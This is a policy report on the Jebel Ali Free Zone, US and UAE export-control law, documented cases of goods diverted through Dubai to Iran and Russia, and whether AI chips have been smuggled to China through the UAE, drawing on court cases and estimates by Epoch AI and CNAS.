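# Jebel Ali Free Zone and the Suspected Diversion of AI Chips Through the UAE

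## What is Jebel Ali Free Zone, and which rules apply to a chip that passes through it?

Jebel Ali Free Zone (JAFZA) is a trading, warehousing and light-industrial district at the western end of Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A free zone has its own company registration and customs rules, and firms can store goods there and re-export them without paying import duty. JAFZA opened in 1985 under a decree by Dubai's ruler, with 19 companies. By 2025 it had more than 11,000, from over 150 countries. It covers 57 square kilometres and belongs to DP World, the state-owned ports group that also runs Jebel Ali port next door.

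The zone has drawn attention in AI policy because of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. US cases have long tied firms in JAFZA and other UAE free zones to goods that ended up in Iran and Russia. Some analysts fear that AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, could reach China the same way.

### The zone and the port

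"Jebel Ali" can mean the free zone (JAFZA) or the port. The port, which opened in 1979, is a set of quays and container yards where a container can change ships without entering the free zone. A company with a JAFZA address can also receive goods by air, since Al Maktoum airport is 24 kilometres away, and air freight suits servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. A JAFZA address on an invoice is therefore weak evidence that the cargo passed through the port.

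The port handled about 15.6 million TEU (standard twenty-foot containers) in 2025, slightly above the 15.5 million of 2024, according to the Dubai newspaper البيان, in *دبي خامس أكبر مركز شحن بحري عالمياً* (2026). Cargo volumes in and out of Dubai rose by about 9% that year. These figures predate the Iran war of 2026. Six months into the war, Albarakati (2026) reported in *Gulf’s biggest port Jebel Ali waits for the war to end* that DP World was spending $100 million a month to keep the port ready for a recovery. Gnana (2026) described in *Gulftainer expansion to absorb 90% of UAE container demand if Hormuz shuts* how Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz sent ships to Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast, where traffic rose sharply. Goods still reach the Jebel Ali area, but many take a longer route. Between March and November, DP World moved a million containers between the east coast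 and Jebel Ali, according to عيشو (2026), in *«دي بي ورلد» تنقل مليون حاوية بين الساحل الشرقي للدولة وجبل علي*.

The main benefits the zone offers companies have changed little since 1985. *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, compiled by the Wisconsin Project, a US group that tracks weapons proliferation, lists the founding terms as no local capital or ownership requirements, no import or export duties, and no personal or corporate taxes. A foreigner can own the whole firm, rent a warehouse or only an office, bring goods in, repack them, sell them to a neighbour and re-export them (send them on to another country).

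Each of these freedoms has an ordinary commercial use. A Korean electronics maker can keep one stock for the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia, pay no duty on goods that will never enter the UAE market, and relabel boxes once it knows where they will be sold. It can also register quickly and needs no local partner. The same freedoms are useful to diverters. Quick registration lets them replace a front company (a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real buyer) as soon as it is blacklisted. Foreign ownership means no local partner has to know what the company does. Storing goods in a warehouse for weeks puts time and a second set of papers between the American seller and the final buyer.

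The port's location also makes diversion easier to hide. In normal times, ships leave Jebel Ali often for Iran, Asia and Africa, so an onward shipment attracts no notice. The Wisconsin Project puts trade with Iran through Dubai's ports at 12 billion dirhams in 2001, up from 4.3 billion in 1997, and counts more than 300 Iranian companies known to have operated in JAFZA by 2005. Most of that trade may well have been legal, but its volume makes an illegal consignment hard to pick out.

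### What US law requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover the original export from the United States, any re-export from one foreign country to another, and any transfer to a new user within the same foreign country. A Dubai trader who has never visited the United States can therefore break US law by selling a server to another company in Dubai. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, which is why they apply to an Nvidia chip fabricated in Taiwan.

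A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS gives controlled items classification numbers, with AI accelerators under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Paragraph "a" of each covers the most powerful items, and paragraph "b" covers a weaker tier. The main measure is "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. The rules of October 2023 set the principal threshold for paragraph "a" at 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Ordinary office computers score far below the threshold, and many need no licence for the UAE.

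A seller needs a licence to send AI chips to the UAE, or to move them between users there, unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved entities, meaning UAE bodies or companies that BIS has cleared by name. Ordinary JAFZA traders are not on the list. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) kept this requirement when it otherwise raised the UAE's standing in July 2026. BIS also enforces the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they are, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by buying through a Dubai subsidiary, provided that the seller knows who the parent is.

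The Entity List is one of two further tools that concern the buyer. It names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply, and BIS usually refuses the licence. Because the list works by name, a diverter can keep buying through a newly registered company with a nominee owner until BIS links the company to the diverter.

The other tool is the end-use check, an on-site visit to a foreign party. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for firms trading with the UAE, officials may visit before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have shipped, even if the shipment didn't need a licence. A visit can confirm that a server is where it should be that day, but not where it will be a month later. BIS keeps an export control officer at the Dubai consulate. If BIS cannot verify a company, it may add the company to its Unverified List or the Entity List.

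### What UAE law requires

The UAE passed its first general law on strategic goods in 2007. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020) gives the penalty for breaking it as at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $140,000), or both. A committee formed in 2009 ran the export control system, and its executive office issued the permits.

The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation* (2021) replaced that law in January 2022. It keeps the minimum prison term of one year, still as an alternative or addition to a fine, and doubles the maximum fine for individuals to one million dirhams. Companies face fines of 200,000 to two million dirhams, and a court may dissolve them. An attempt carries the same punishment as a completed offence, and convicted foreigners face deportation after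 serving their sentences. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (15) of 2022* (2022) then abolished the old committee and gave its work to the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation (EOCN), which sits under the foreign ministry.

The decree-law does not exempt free zones. Article 2 applies it to the whole country "including the free zones", and its definition of import includes bringing goods in through one. In *Navigating Export Controls*, the lawyers Alaqaileh and Al-Azzeh also read the law as requiring a free-zone company to get a permit like anyone else, with a separate one for every shipment. *Cabinet Resolution No. (97) of 2024*, which sets out the procedure, limits each permit to 60 days. The EOCN can demand an end-user certificate, a document naming the final recipient, when it thinks one is necessary.

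All of this depends on whether the item is on the UAE's control list. The UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export-control regimes, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes, but it has adopted their lists. Those lists cover missile technology, nuclear supplies, chemical and biological items, and (under the Wassenaar Arrangement) conventional arms and dual-use goods. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025* (2025) approved the current UAE list in November 2025 and repealed the 2020 list.

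The UAE's control list only loosely matches American chip controls. The computer category of the UAE Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) has no counterpart to the American entry 4A090. The nearest entry, 4A003.b, covers digital computers whose "adjusted peak performance", a measure of 64-bit arithmetic, exceeds 29 weighted teraflops. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 34 teraflops in that format, so a server with eight of them would reach about 80 even at the formula's lower weighting of 0.3, well above the threshold. But 64-bit arithmetic matters mostly for scientific simulation, while AI work runs largely at 16 bits or fewer. A designer can therefore cut a chip's 64-bit speed without making it worse for AI, and the entry could then miss servers that are powerful for AI. Another entry covers "neural computers", meaning hardware built to imitate neurons,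 which a conventional accelerator does not obviously do.

American guidance suggests that goods merely passing through the UAE usually do not need consent. The U.S. Commerce Department mentions consent for transit or transshipment (moving cargo through an intermediate port on its way elsewhere) only for items on the nuclear suppliers' list. The UAE's own rules are broader. Article 1 of the decree-law defines "circulation" to include transshipment, cargo that stays aboard its ship during a call, and sealed cargo moving between two UAE ports. Article 9 forbids circulating any listed goods without a permit. The 2024 regulation lists the same forms of movement in its definition of a permit.

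American officials do not seem to have missed a recent change. The UAE Cabinet's *Schedule of Service Fees of the Executive Office* (2018) already listed a 150-dirham fee for a transit permit and for a transshipment permit covering strategic goods and chemicals. BIS's *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information* also contains the nuclear-only sentence. That older page still names the abolished committee as the licensing authority, so the current guide may have carried the sentence over from it. The better reading of the law is that every listed item needs a permit even to pass through, but the statutes don't show how often the EOCN requires one in practice.

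### One server, step by step

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server with eight H100s to Trader A, a JAFZA company that names a Dubai data centre as the end user, although the real buyer is in China.

The manufacturer sees an order, a company name and an end-user statement. It can check the names against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines eleven US government lists, but a new front company will pass. Exporting the server to Trader A without a licence breaks US law even before the server reaches Dubai, because Trader A is not an approved entity. If the manufacturer obtains a licence by relying on a false end-user statement, the offence is making that statement, and the manufacturer may be innocent. When ordinary electronics need no licence for the UAE, the sale looks lawful, and the crime is selling them while knowing that they will go on to a forbidden user or country.

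When the server arrives, customs officers see a declaration with a value and a customs code. Alaqaileh and Al-Azzeh point out that customs codes describe goods broadly, for duty and tax purposes, and leave out the technical details that decide whether export controls apply. An officer may therefore see only "computer". This server exceeds the 29-teraflop threshold, so Trader A needs an EOCN import permit. Without one, the UAE offence begins on arrival.

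Storage is legal under both systems if it fits the terms of the licence and the permit. As landlord, DP World knows its tenant and the lease but has no particular reason to know what a crate contains. A BIS officer who visited at this stage might find that a server has sat for weeks in a trader's warehouse instead of the data centre named in the licence.

Trader A now sells the server to Trader B, two doors away. Trader B puts it in a new box and writes an invoice for "computer parts" that leaves out the manufacturer. Repacking and re-invoicing are normal trade practices that distributors use to hide their supplier from customers. But the sale itself is a transfer within the country under the EAR and needs BIS's authorisation. Under UAE law, a permit holder also needs a new permit to pass listed goods to anyone else, and giving false information to get one is a separate crime.

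Trader B books the box to Hong Kong. This re-export of a controlled AI server without a licence is the clearest breach of US law. The carrier sees only Trader B's name, a weight and a vague description. The manufacturer sees nothing, and neither does BIS, because a shipment between two foreign places involves no US export filing. US customs officers have worked in Dubai since 2005, but their task was to screen cargo bound for the United States.

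The result may differ under UAE law. If Trader B applies for a re-export permit and truthfully names a civilian Chinese buyer, the EOCN looks for a peaceful purpose, a valid trade licence, information about the route, and parties who are not on the UAE's own prohibition lists. The 2024 regulation does not list a US licence as a condition. The shipment could therefore be a crime under US law but legal under UAE law, and a UAE prosecutor would have a case only if Trader B had skipped the permit or lied to get it.

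If the server had only changed ships at the port, no free-zone trader would have handled it, though it would formally still have needed a transshipment permit. UAE inspectors must photograph the number on a container's lock and compare it with the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo. A match is good evidence that nobody opened the container on the way, but it doesn't show that the cargo description was true when the container was locked.

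## What has been caught moving through Jebel Ali to Iran and Russia, and what has the UAE done?

Investigators have traced goods ranging from centrifuge parts to office computers through the UAE to Iran, and have linked some UAE traders to shipments to Russia. Most of the records name only "Dubai" or "the UAE". A few name Jebel Ali port, and fewer still the free zone. The electronics in these cases were mostly ordinary components and computers, not AI accelerators.

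### The record up to 2017

The Wisconsin Project chronology lists well over a hundred events between 1971 and 2017. Many of the early cases concern weapons programmes. In October 2003, for example, authorities seized five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. An associate of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, had sent them through Dubai.

Computers appear regularly in diversion cases from the late 1990s. Between 2001 and 2003, according to the US Commerce Department, a UAE firm called Super Net Computers ordered servers, motherboards and chassis from the United States and forwarded them to Iran. In a much larger case, the Iranian company Business Machinery World Wide and two Dubai subsidiaries pleaded guilty in August 2013 over exports of more than $30 million in computer parts to Iran. A year later, Borna Faizy and Touraj Ghavidel pleaded guilty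 to shipping $12 million of computer equipment to Iran. They had declared the UAE as the destination and used freight forwarders in Dubai.

The two guilty pleas are firmer evidence than the charges in more recent cases, but neither is tied to JAFZA. One of the 2013 subsidiaries was Servex DWC LLC, and "DWC" normally marks a company in Dubai World Central, a separate free zone around Al Maktoum airport. In the other case, Jirair Avanessian admitted sending vacuum pumps, which can be used to enrich uranium, to Iran through a UAE free zone that the chronology does not name. JAFZA comes up mainly as the location of 300 Iranian companies, and the chronology does not give the number that broke any law.

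### Bahram Ostovari's company in the free zone

The clearest link to JAFZA is the case of Bahram Ostovari, an Iranian who became a permanent US resident in May 2020 and ran a railway-signalling company in Tehran. In 2003 he founded MH-SYS FZCO, an equipment reseller based in JAFZA. A second Dubai company, Match Systech, followed in 2019. Prosecutors describe both as front companies in the indictment, *United States of America v. Bahram Mohammad Ostovari* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

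The early orders were small. In 2018 an MH-SYS employee bought three microcontroller development kits from one American company and a radio-frequency amplifier from another, and signed a certificate naming MH-SYS as the amplifier's end user. The kits and the amplifier then went to Tehran "by passenger", presumably in a traveler's luggage.

In May 2020 a BIS export control officer asked MH-SYS whether it was really the end user. Prosecutors say Ostovari told an employee to reply that the items were only samples and had not been sold. If the officer asked to see them, the employee was to say that the company had no room to keep samples for more than six months. Less than three weeks after the officer's inquiry, Match Systech ordered the first of 150 touch-screen computers for train drivers from a Taiwanese manufacturer.

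Those computers cost $262,500 in total, about the price of one AI server. They used Intel Atom processors, low-power chips for industrial machines. They left Jebel Ali port for Bandar Abbas in Iran on 2 March 2021, along with 25 computer modules. In November 2024, 40 more touch-screen computers flew from Dubai to Tehran on Mahan Air, an Iranian airline, after the Tehran company paid about $150,000 in cash. Later that month, 75 power supplies bought from an American distributor went by sea from Jebel Ali. The case involves a free-zone company, but the indictment doesn't state whether the warehouse that held the 2021 shipment was inside the zone.

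The shipping papers in Dubai gave the true destination. The 2021 bill of lading named the Tehran company as the recipient, and MH-SYS gave its freight forwarder an export permit that listed the same company as the end user. The false statements prosecutors describe were made to American suppliers, BIS and a bank in the UAE. By June 2020, MH-SYS's auditors had said they could not complete the audit because the books showed dealings with an Iranian company.

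Kim, Burkhard and Albright argue in *Iranian Engineering Company CEO Arrested for Allegedly Shipping Sophisticated Electronics* that the suppliers and the UAE should have checked the stated end users and inspected shipments bound for Iran. Better checks by suppliers might have worked, since checking who controlled MH-SYS would have led to Tehran. Port inspections look less promising, because an officer who opened the 2021 container would have found roughly the goods listed on the invoice, bound for the destination on the bill of lading. To stop the shipment, the UAE would have had to enforce an American embargo on ordinary industrial computers.

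Federal agents arrested Ostovari at Los Angeles airport in July 2025. He pleaded not guilty, and a judge released him on a $1.3 million bond and set his trial for 2 September 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Iranian Engineering Company Arrested for Allegedly Shipping Sophisticated Electronics*. The charges are allegations unless a court has since convicted him.

### Jamshid Ghomi's networking equipment

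The case against Jamshid Ghomi involves more cargo and more sensitive customers. Ghomi, a dual US-Iranian national, runs Faraz Pardaz Rayaneh, a computer-networking company in Tehran with annual sales of more than $10 million. Agents arrested him in California on 3 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* that the company supplied American networking equipment to Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2017 to 2023, and networking, security and encryption equipment to the defence ministry from 2014 to 2022.

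Ghomi allegedly made hundreds of purchases through his own eBay and PayPal accounts and had them sent to intermediaries in the UAE. Between 2014 and 2018 he arranged for more than 250 metric tons of networking equipment to reach Iran, using freight forwarders and intermediaries in Dubai to hide the destination. In 2023 he also bought directly from suppliers in Minnesota and Nebraska through a UAE front company.

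Prosecutors say he told his partners in the UAE to keep his name off the shipping papers and leave invoices out of consignments for Iran. At least twice, he had them hide American computer equipment inside larger shipments. Unlike the Ostovari shipments, these seem to have been arranged in case someone along the route inspected them.

Ghomi entered no plea at his first court appearance, and ABC News (2026) reported that his arraignment was set for 13 July. The Justice Department's account mentions neither JAFZA nor Jebel Ali port, so the case is evidence only about Dubai in general, though some of those 250 tons may well have gone through the port.

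### A satellite antenna from Shanghai

In May 2026 the Financial Times' *Iran's Guards used UAE company to buy military satellite equipment* used leaked contracts, shipping records and satellite images to trace a motorised Chinese antenna, 4.5 metres across, to Iran. Telesun, a satellite communications company in the emirate of Ras al Khaimah, was the buyer's agent. The antenna and its accessories weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes.

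A Chinese ship brought the container from Shanghai to Jebel Ali port on 28 August 2025, and it stayed there for almost three months. An Iranian ship, the Rama III, called at the same quay on 23 November and left the next day. It then broadcast a position off Oman, but a satellite image from 25 November showed it was not there. Four days later, a ship of the same size, shape and colour appeared in images of Bandar Abbas, the delivery port named in the documents.

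The recipient was an Iranian telecommunications company working for Saman Industrial Group. The United States had sanctioned Saman in December 2023 as a front for the research arm of the Revolutionary Guards' Aerospace Force, which runs missile and drone programmes and later attacked the UAE.

This case involves the port, and the newspaper does not mention JAFZA. It's hard to say which laws the shipment broke. The antenna was Chinese, so American export rules would apply only if it contained enough controlled American technology. The recipient itself was not under Western sanctions, and the newspaper reported no charges. UN sanctions on Iran had returned in September 2025, two months before delivery, but it is unclear whether they covered this antenna. Telesun and the UAE foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

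### Russia and the American blacklists

Russia began buying more electronics through third countries after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Western governments cut off direct sales. The UAE exported about $24 million of microchips to Russia that year, roughly fifteen times the 2021 figure, according to Russian customs data compiled by the Free Russia Foundation, an advocacy group. Customs data record a chip's category and price but usually not its computing power, though $24 million is too small a sum to suggest a large trade in AI servers.

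Western governments have concentrated on parts that Russia needs for weapons. Their "common high priority list" consists mostly of electronic components that investigators have recovered from Russian weapons in Ukraine or that Russia needs to make more weapons. Many are cheap and widely sold, so a trader can get them without dealing with a manufacturer.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added HAS General Trading, a Dubai company, for sending or trying to send controlled American goods through the UAE to both Iran and Russia. The notice doesn't identify the goods, although two of the company's other names include the word "Aviation". It also listed three Turkish companies and one Indian company for diverting goods to Russia, so the UAE was one of several routes there.

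BIS also listed Smart Mail Services, which has addresses in Dubai and Iran, for helping a smuggling network run by Hossein Hatefi Ardakani. That network supported the same Revolutionary Guards research arm that Saman allegedly served. BIS's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024) had already named Khalaj Trading and its principal for sending controlled American goods to Iran through the UAE.

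None of the UAE addresses in the September 2025 notice is in Jebel Ali. HAS General Trading had offices near the Burj Khalifa, and Smart Mail Services had offices on Sheikh Zayed Road and in Deira. Their cargo could still have moved through Jebel Ali, because the notice lists companies' offices and not their shipping routes. Match Systech, for instance, shipped through Jebel Ali port, though prosecutors describe it only as a Dubai company.

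The US Treasury has its own sanctions list, which can cut a company off from the dollar system as well as from American goods. In 2013 it sanctioned DFS Worldwide for shipping goods from Dubai to Tehran for the Revolutionary Guards, and in 2017 it named Royal Pearl General Trading, a UAE company, as a front for Iran's missile programme. Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iranian-Affiliated Fraud Network Targeting American Companies* (2026) reproduces the announcement of more recent US sanctions on a network that used fake websites to pose as real American companies. Its members sought spectrum analysers and security detectors for Iran's defence ministry and used intermediaries in Dubai to receive the goods.

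### What the UAE has done

The UAE's best-documented seizures came in 2008 and 2009, soon after it passed its first strategic-goods law. In March 2008 it reportedly stopped the import and re-export of 240 kilograms of zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors. That August it impounded specialised aluminium tubes from Malaysia and seized Chinese titanium sheets bound for Iran. In September, acting on American intelligence, it impounded aluminium sheets suitable for ballistic missiles. In July 2009 it seized a North Korean military shipment bound for Iran aboard the ANL Australia.

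These seizures show that the UAE can stop cargo when it has good information and wants to act. But the goods were weapons or materials for weapons programmes, not computers.

Cargo screening with the United States has been similarly limited. The Container Security Initiative, which brought US customs officers to Dubai, covers only cargo bound for the United States, and a separate agreement of May 2005 covered radioactive material. Neither would normally detect a container of networking equipment going to Iran. The UAE has also acted against financial channels. In 2013 its central bank revoked Al Hilal Exchange's licence for money-laundering violations, the same month the US Treasury sanctioned the firm for serving an Iranian bank.

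The war in Ukraine brought new pressure on the UAE. Western officials visited in 2023 to ask for tighter controls on trade with Russia, and the UAE considered requiring export licences for chips. It is unclear whether that requirement ever took effect. The UAE's general control list would not be a substitute, since it would almost certainly not cover an Intel Atom processor.

There is also little sign of prosecutions in the UAE. The Justice Department's announcements on Ostovari and Ghomi credit only American agencies with the investigations, and neither mentions a parallel Emirati case. The UAE may cancel a trade licence or deport someone without announcing it, and outsiders can't count those actions.

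*Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers an explanation for much of this record. Emirati authorities respect UN sanctions but usually decline to enforce those that the United States or the European Union impose alone. That would explain why they seized missile-grade metal while train computers left with accurate papers. Washington sees this as a loophole, though Abu Dhabi can see it as ordinary trade with a neighbour, which UAE law allows.

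In August 2026 Afra Al Hameli, a UAE foreign ministry official, rejected allegations about the country's economic relationship with Iran. She said the UAE was committed to protecting the international financial system "in line with international law and the highest global standards" (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director of the Strategic Communications Department at MoFA*, 2026). Her statement did not discuss particular companies or shipments.

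### The war and the trade with Iran

Before the war, the UAE supplied more than 30% of Iran's imports, worth about $21 billion in 2024, according to *UAE halts all trade with Iran after new missile fire in Gulf* (Rising, 2026). CSIS cites UAE statistics showing that 95% of the country's direct non-oil exports to Iran that year were re-exports, meaning goods first imported from other countries.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing at its Gulf neighbours as well. By May it had launched more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE, more than at any other country. The UAE closed its embassy in Tehran and reportedly revoked the visas of Iranian residents, and most trade stopped. Iran Daily's *Iran shifts trade to alternative ports as UAE’s Jebel Ali stalls* described Iranian trade moving to ports in Pakistan, India and Oman. Iran Daily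 is state-owned and had reason to play down the damage, but CSIS also notes that Pakistan reportedly authorised re-exports to Iran through its territory in April.

CSIS concluded that the UAE route was "unlikely to endure" and expected Iran to rely more on Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. It wrote this before the UAE had announced any change in trade policy, and events since then have been mixed.

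Trade began to recover as soon as the fighting eased. More than 60 container ships crossed the Gulf between the UAE and Iran in July, up from 10 in June, according to The Maritime Executive's *UAE Resumes Cross-Gulf Trade with Iran* (2026). By the end of the month, about one ship a day was sailing each way between Jebel Ali and Bandar Abbas. Volumes were still small by pre-war standards. According to the article, the containers probably held food and medicine more than dual-use electronics, because the route was closely watched. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on inspections.

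On 19 August, the day after reporting two Iranian missiles, the UAE said it had halted all trade and financial transactions with Iran until further notice. The Maritime Executive's *UAE Suspends Trade With Iran Following Antiship Missile Strike* treated this as a second clampdown. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, doubted that anything new had happened, pointing out that Iranian flights were still landing in Dubai and that shipping showed no immediate disruption. The economist Esfandyar Batmanghelidj noted that the UAE had never formally announced the end of its first suspension. He told Al-Monitor (2026) that the UAE had not changed its strategy towards Iran but was under American pressure to support the sanctions campaign.

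CSIS looks right that Iran can no longer depend on the direct sea route. The UAE can close it at short notice and still has reasons to. On 17 November its foreign ministry condemned another Iranian attack on Bahrain. But the July recovery makes a permanent end to the route less likely than CSIS suggested. Traders on both sides resumed business within weeks, during a war, and would probably do so again if the government let them.

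Front companies in Dubai may also keep operating even if the direct shipping route to Iran closes. They can buy American equipment and send it to Pakistan or Oman to be shipped on to Iran. The cargo would then leave Jebel Ali with a permitted destination on its papers, which could make it harder to spot than a container marked for Bandar Abbas.

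## Have AI chips reached China through Jebel Ali?

No known public case traces AI accelerators to China through the Jebel Ali free zone, the port or Dubai more broadly. The most specific claim about the UAE as a whole comes from one anonymous source. The Star's *US probing whether DeepSeek got Nvidia AI chips through Singapore, other countries* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said in January 2025, when US officials were looking into how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained its chips, that organised smuggling to China ran out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The source named no UAE company, port or emirate. American prosecutors have since brought several cases involving routes through Malaysia and Singapore, which makes the source more believable, but no similar UAE case has surfaced.

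The Entity List could contain leads that do not appear in any court case, because BIS can list a company that has not been prosecuted. The September 2025 additions included no address in Jebel Ali, but that was one of many notices, and BIS does not have to specify in a notice what a company shipped.

### The known cases

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that its co-founder Wally Liaw ran a scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham buyer in Southeast Asia, as Gerut reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer. Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.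 They also cite a recording from that December, made the day before US Commerce Department officials came to inspect. In it, Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, and several others allegedly used a hair dryer to help replace the machines' serial-number stickers.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted but allows that none may have gone to China. According to Moon's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (2026), Bloomberg reported in November 2026 on a network of Chinese companies smuggling Nvidia chips, with Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, at its centre.

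Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation, uncovered simpler methods. Alan Hsu told the manufacturer Lenovo that his chips were for an American user. A courier then flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, according to The Wire China. Other chips went to Canada described as "adapters". The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes workers in American warehouses replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

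Three other cases involve small American companies. Department of Justice prosecutors say Janford Realtor, supposedly a property business in Tampa, helped export two batches of chips before agents stopped two more. ALX Solutions opened in California soon after the chip controls took effect (investingLive, 2025). Earthmade Computer, also in California, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Its servers held A100 and H100 accelerators and high-end gaming chips, as Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues note in *5G CATS* (2026). The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui.

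| Case | Value | Chips | Alleged route | Legal status | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | About 80,000, half of them B200s | Front company in Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; a third defendant is at large | Epoch AI, EconoTimes |
| Megaspeed | About $1.7 billion | About 50,000 missing | Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia | Press allegations; no known indictment | Epoch AI |
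| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | H100s and H200s | Singapore and Hong Kong; some through Canada | Guilty pleas from Hsu and his company; charges against two other men | Department of Justice, The Wire China |
| Janford Realtor | $3.9 million in payments from China | 400 A100s exported | Thailand and Malaysia | Indictment | Department of Justice, Gerut |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | About 1,600 H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | Charges against two people in 2025 | investingLive, Epoch AI |
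| Earthmade | More than $300 million | A100s, H100s and gaming chips | Malaysia and Singapore | Indictment and arrest in autumn 2026 | Department of Justice, Kovar |

In all six cases, part of the route ran through Southeast Asia, and none has a known link to the Gulf. Other cases fit the same pattern. Three business partners allegedly invented buyers in Thailand for a $170 million order of 750 servers in 2023, but a supplier's compliance checks stopped the deal. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia, and that its government said it did not know their final destination. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned firms in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). In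 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors accused nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely.

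Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that about 25% of diversion is detected, which means three chips go undetected for every one detected. It based that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives 10% to 60%. This method produced a median estimate of about 530,000.

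The other calculation starts with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and blended the results, giving more weight to the diversion evidence.

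The resale method came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their median estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 smuggled chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

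Neither estimate shows what share of the chips went through the UAE. A chip on sale in Shenzhen is good evidence that some smuggling route works, but it usually doesn't show which one. The diversion evidence does include routes, but nearly 90% of its total comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed. If Epoch AI's median is right, about 380,000 H100-equivalents went to China outside the known cases, and some or none of them may have passed through Dubai. Dividing them in proportion to the known routes would assign none to the UAE, but that assumes investigators were as likely to catch a shipment in Dubai as one in Malaysia.

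None of the six large known cases included a UAE route, which is evidence against the UAE being a main route to China but only weak evidence against it being a minor one. If one smuggling operation in ten used the UAE, and investigators were equally likely to catch any operation, there would be a 53% chance that six known cases included no UAE route. If a third of operations used the UAE, the chance would be only 9%.

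### Reasons for suspicion

The Iranian cases show that traders in Dubai already have the skills needed to smuggle AI chips. They could also move large quantities. Jamshid Ghomi allegedly sent 250 metric tons of networking equipment to Iran. An eight-chip Nvidia server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a shipment of the same weight could contain about 1,900 servers, with about 15,000 chips.

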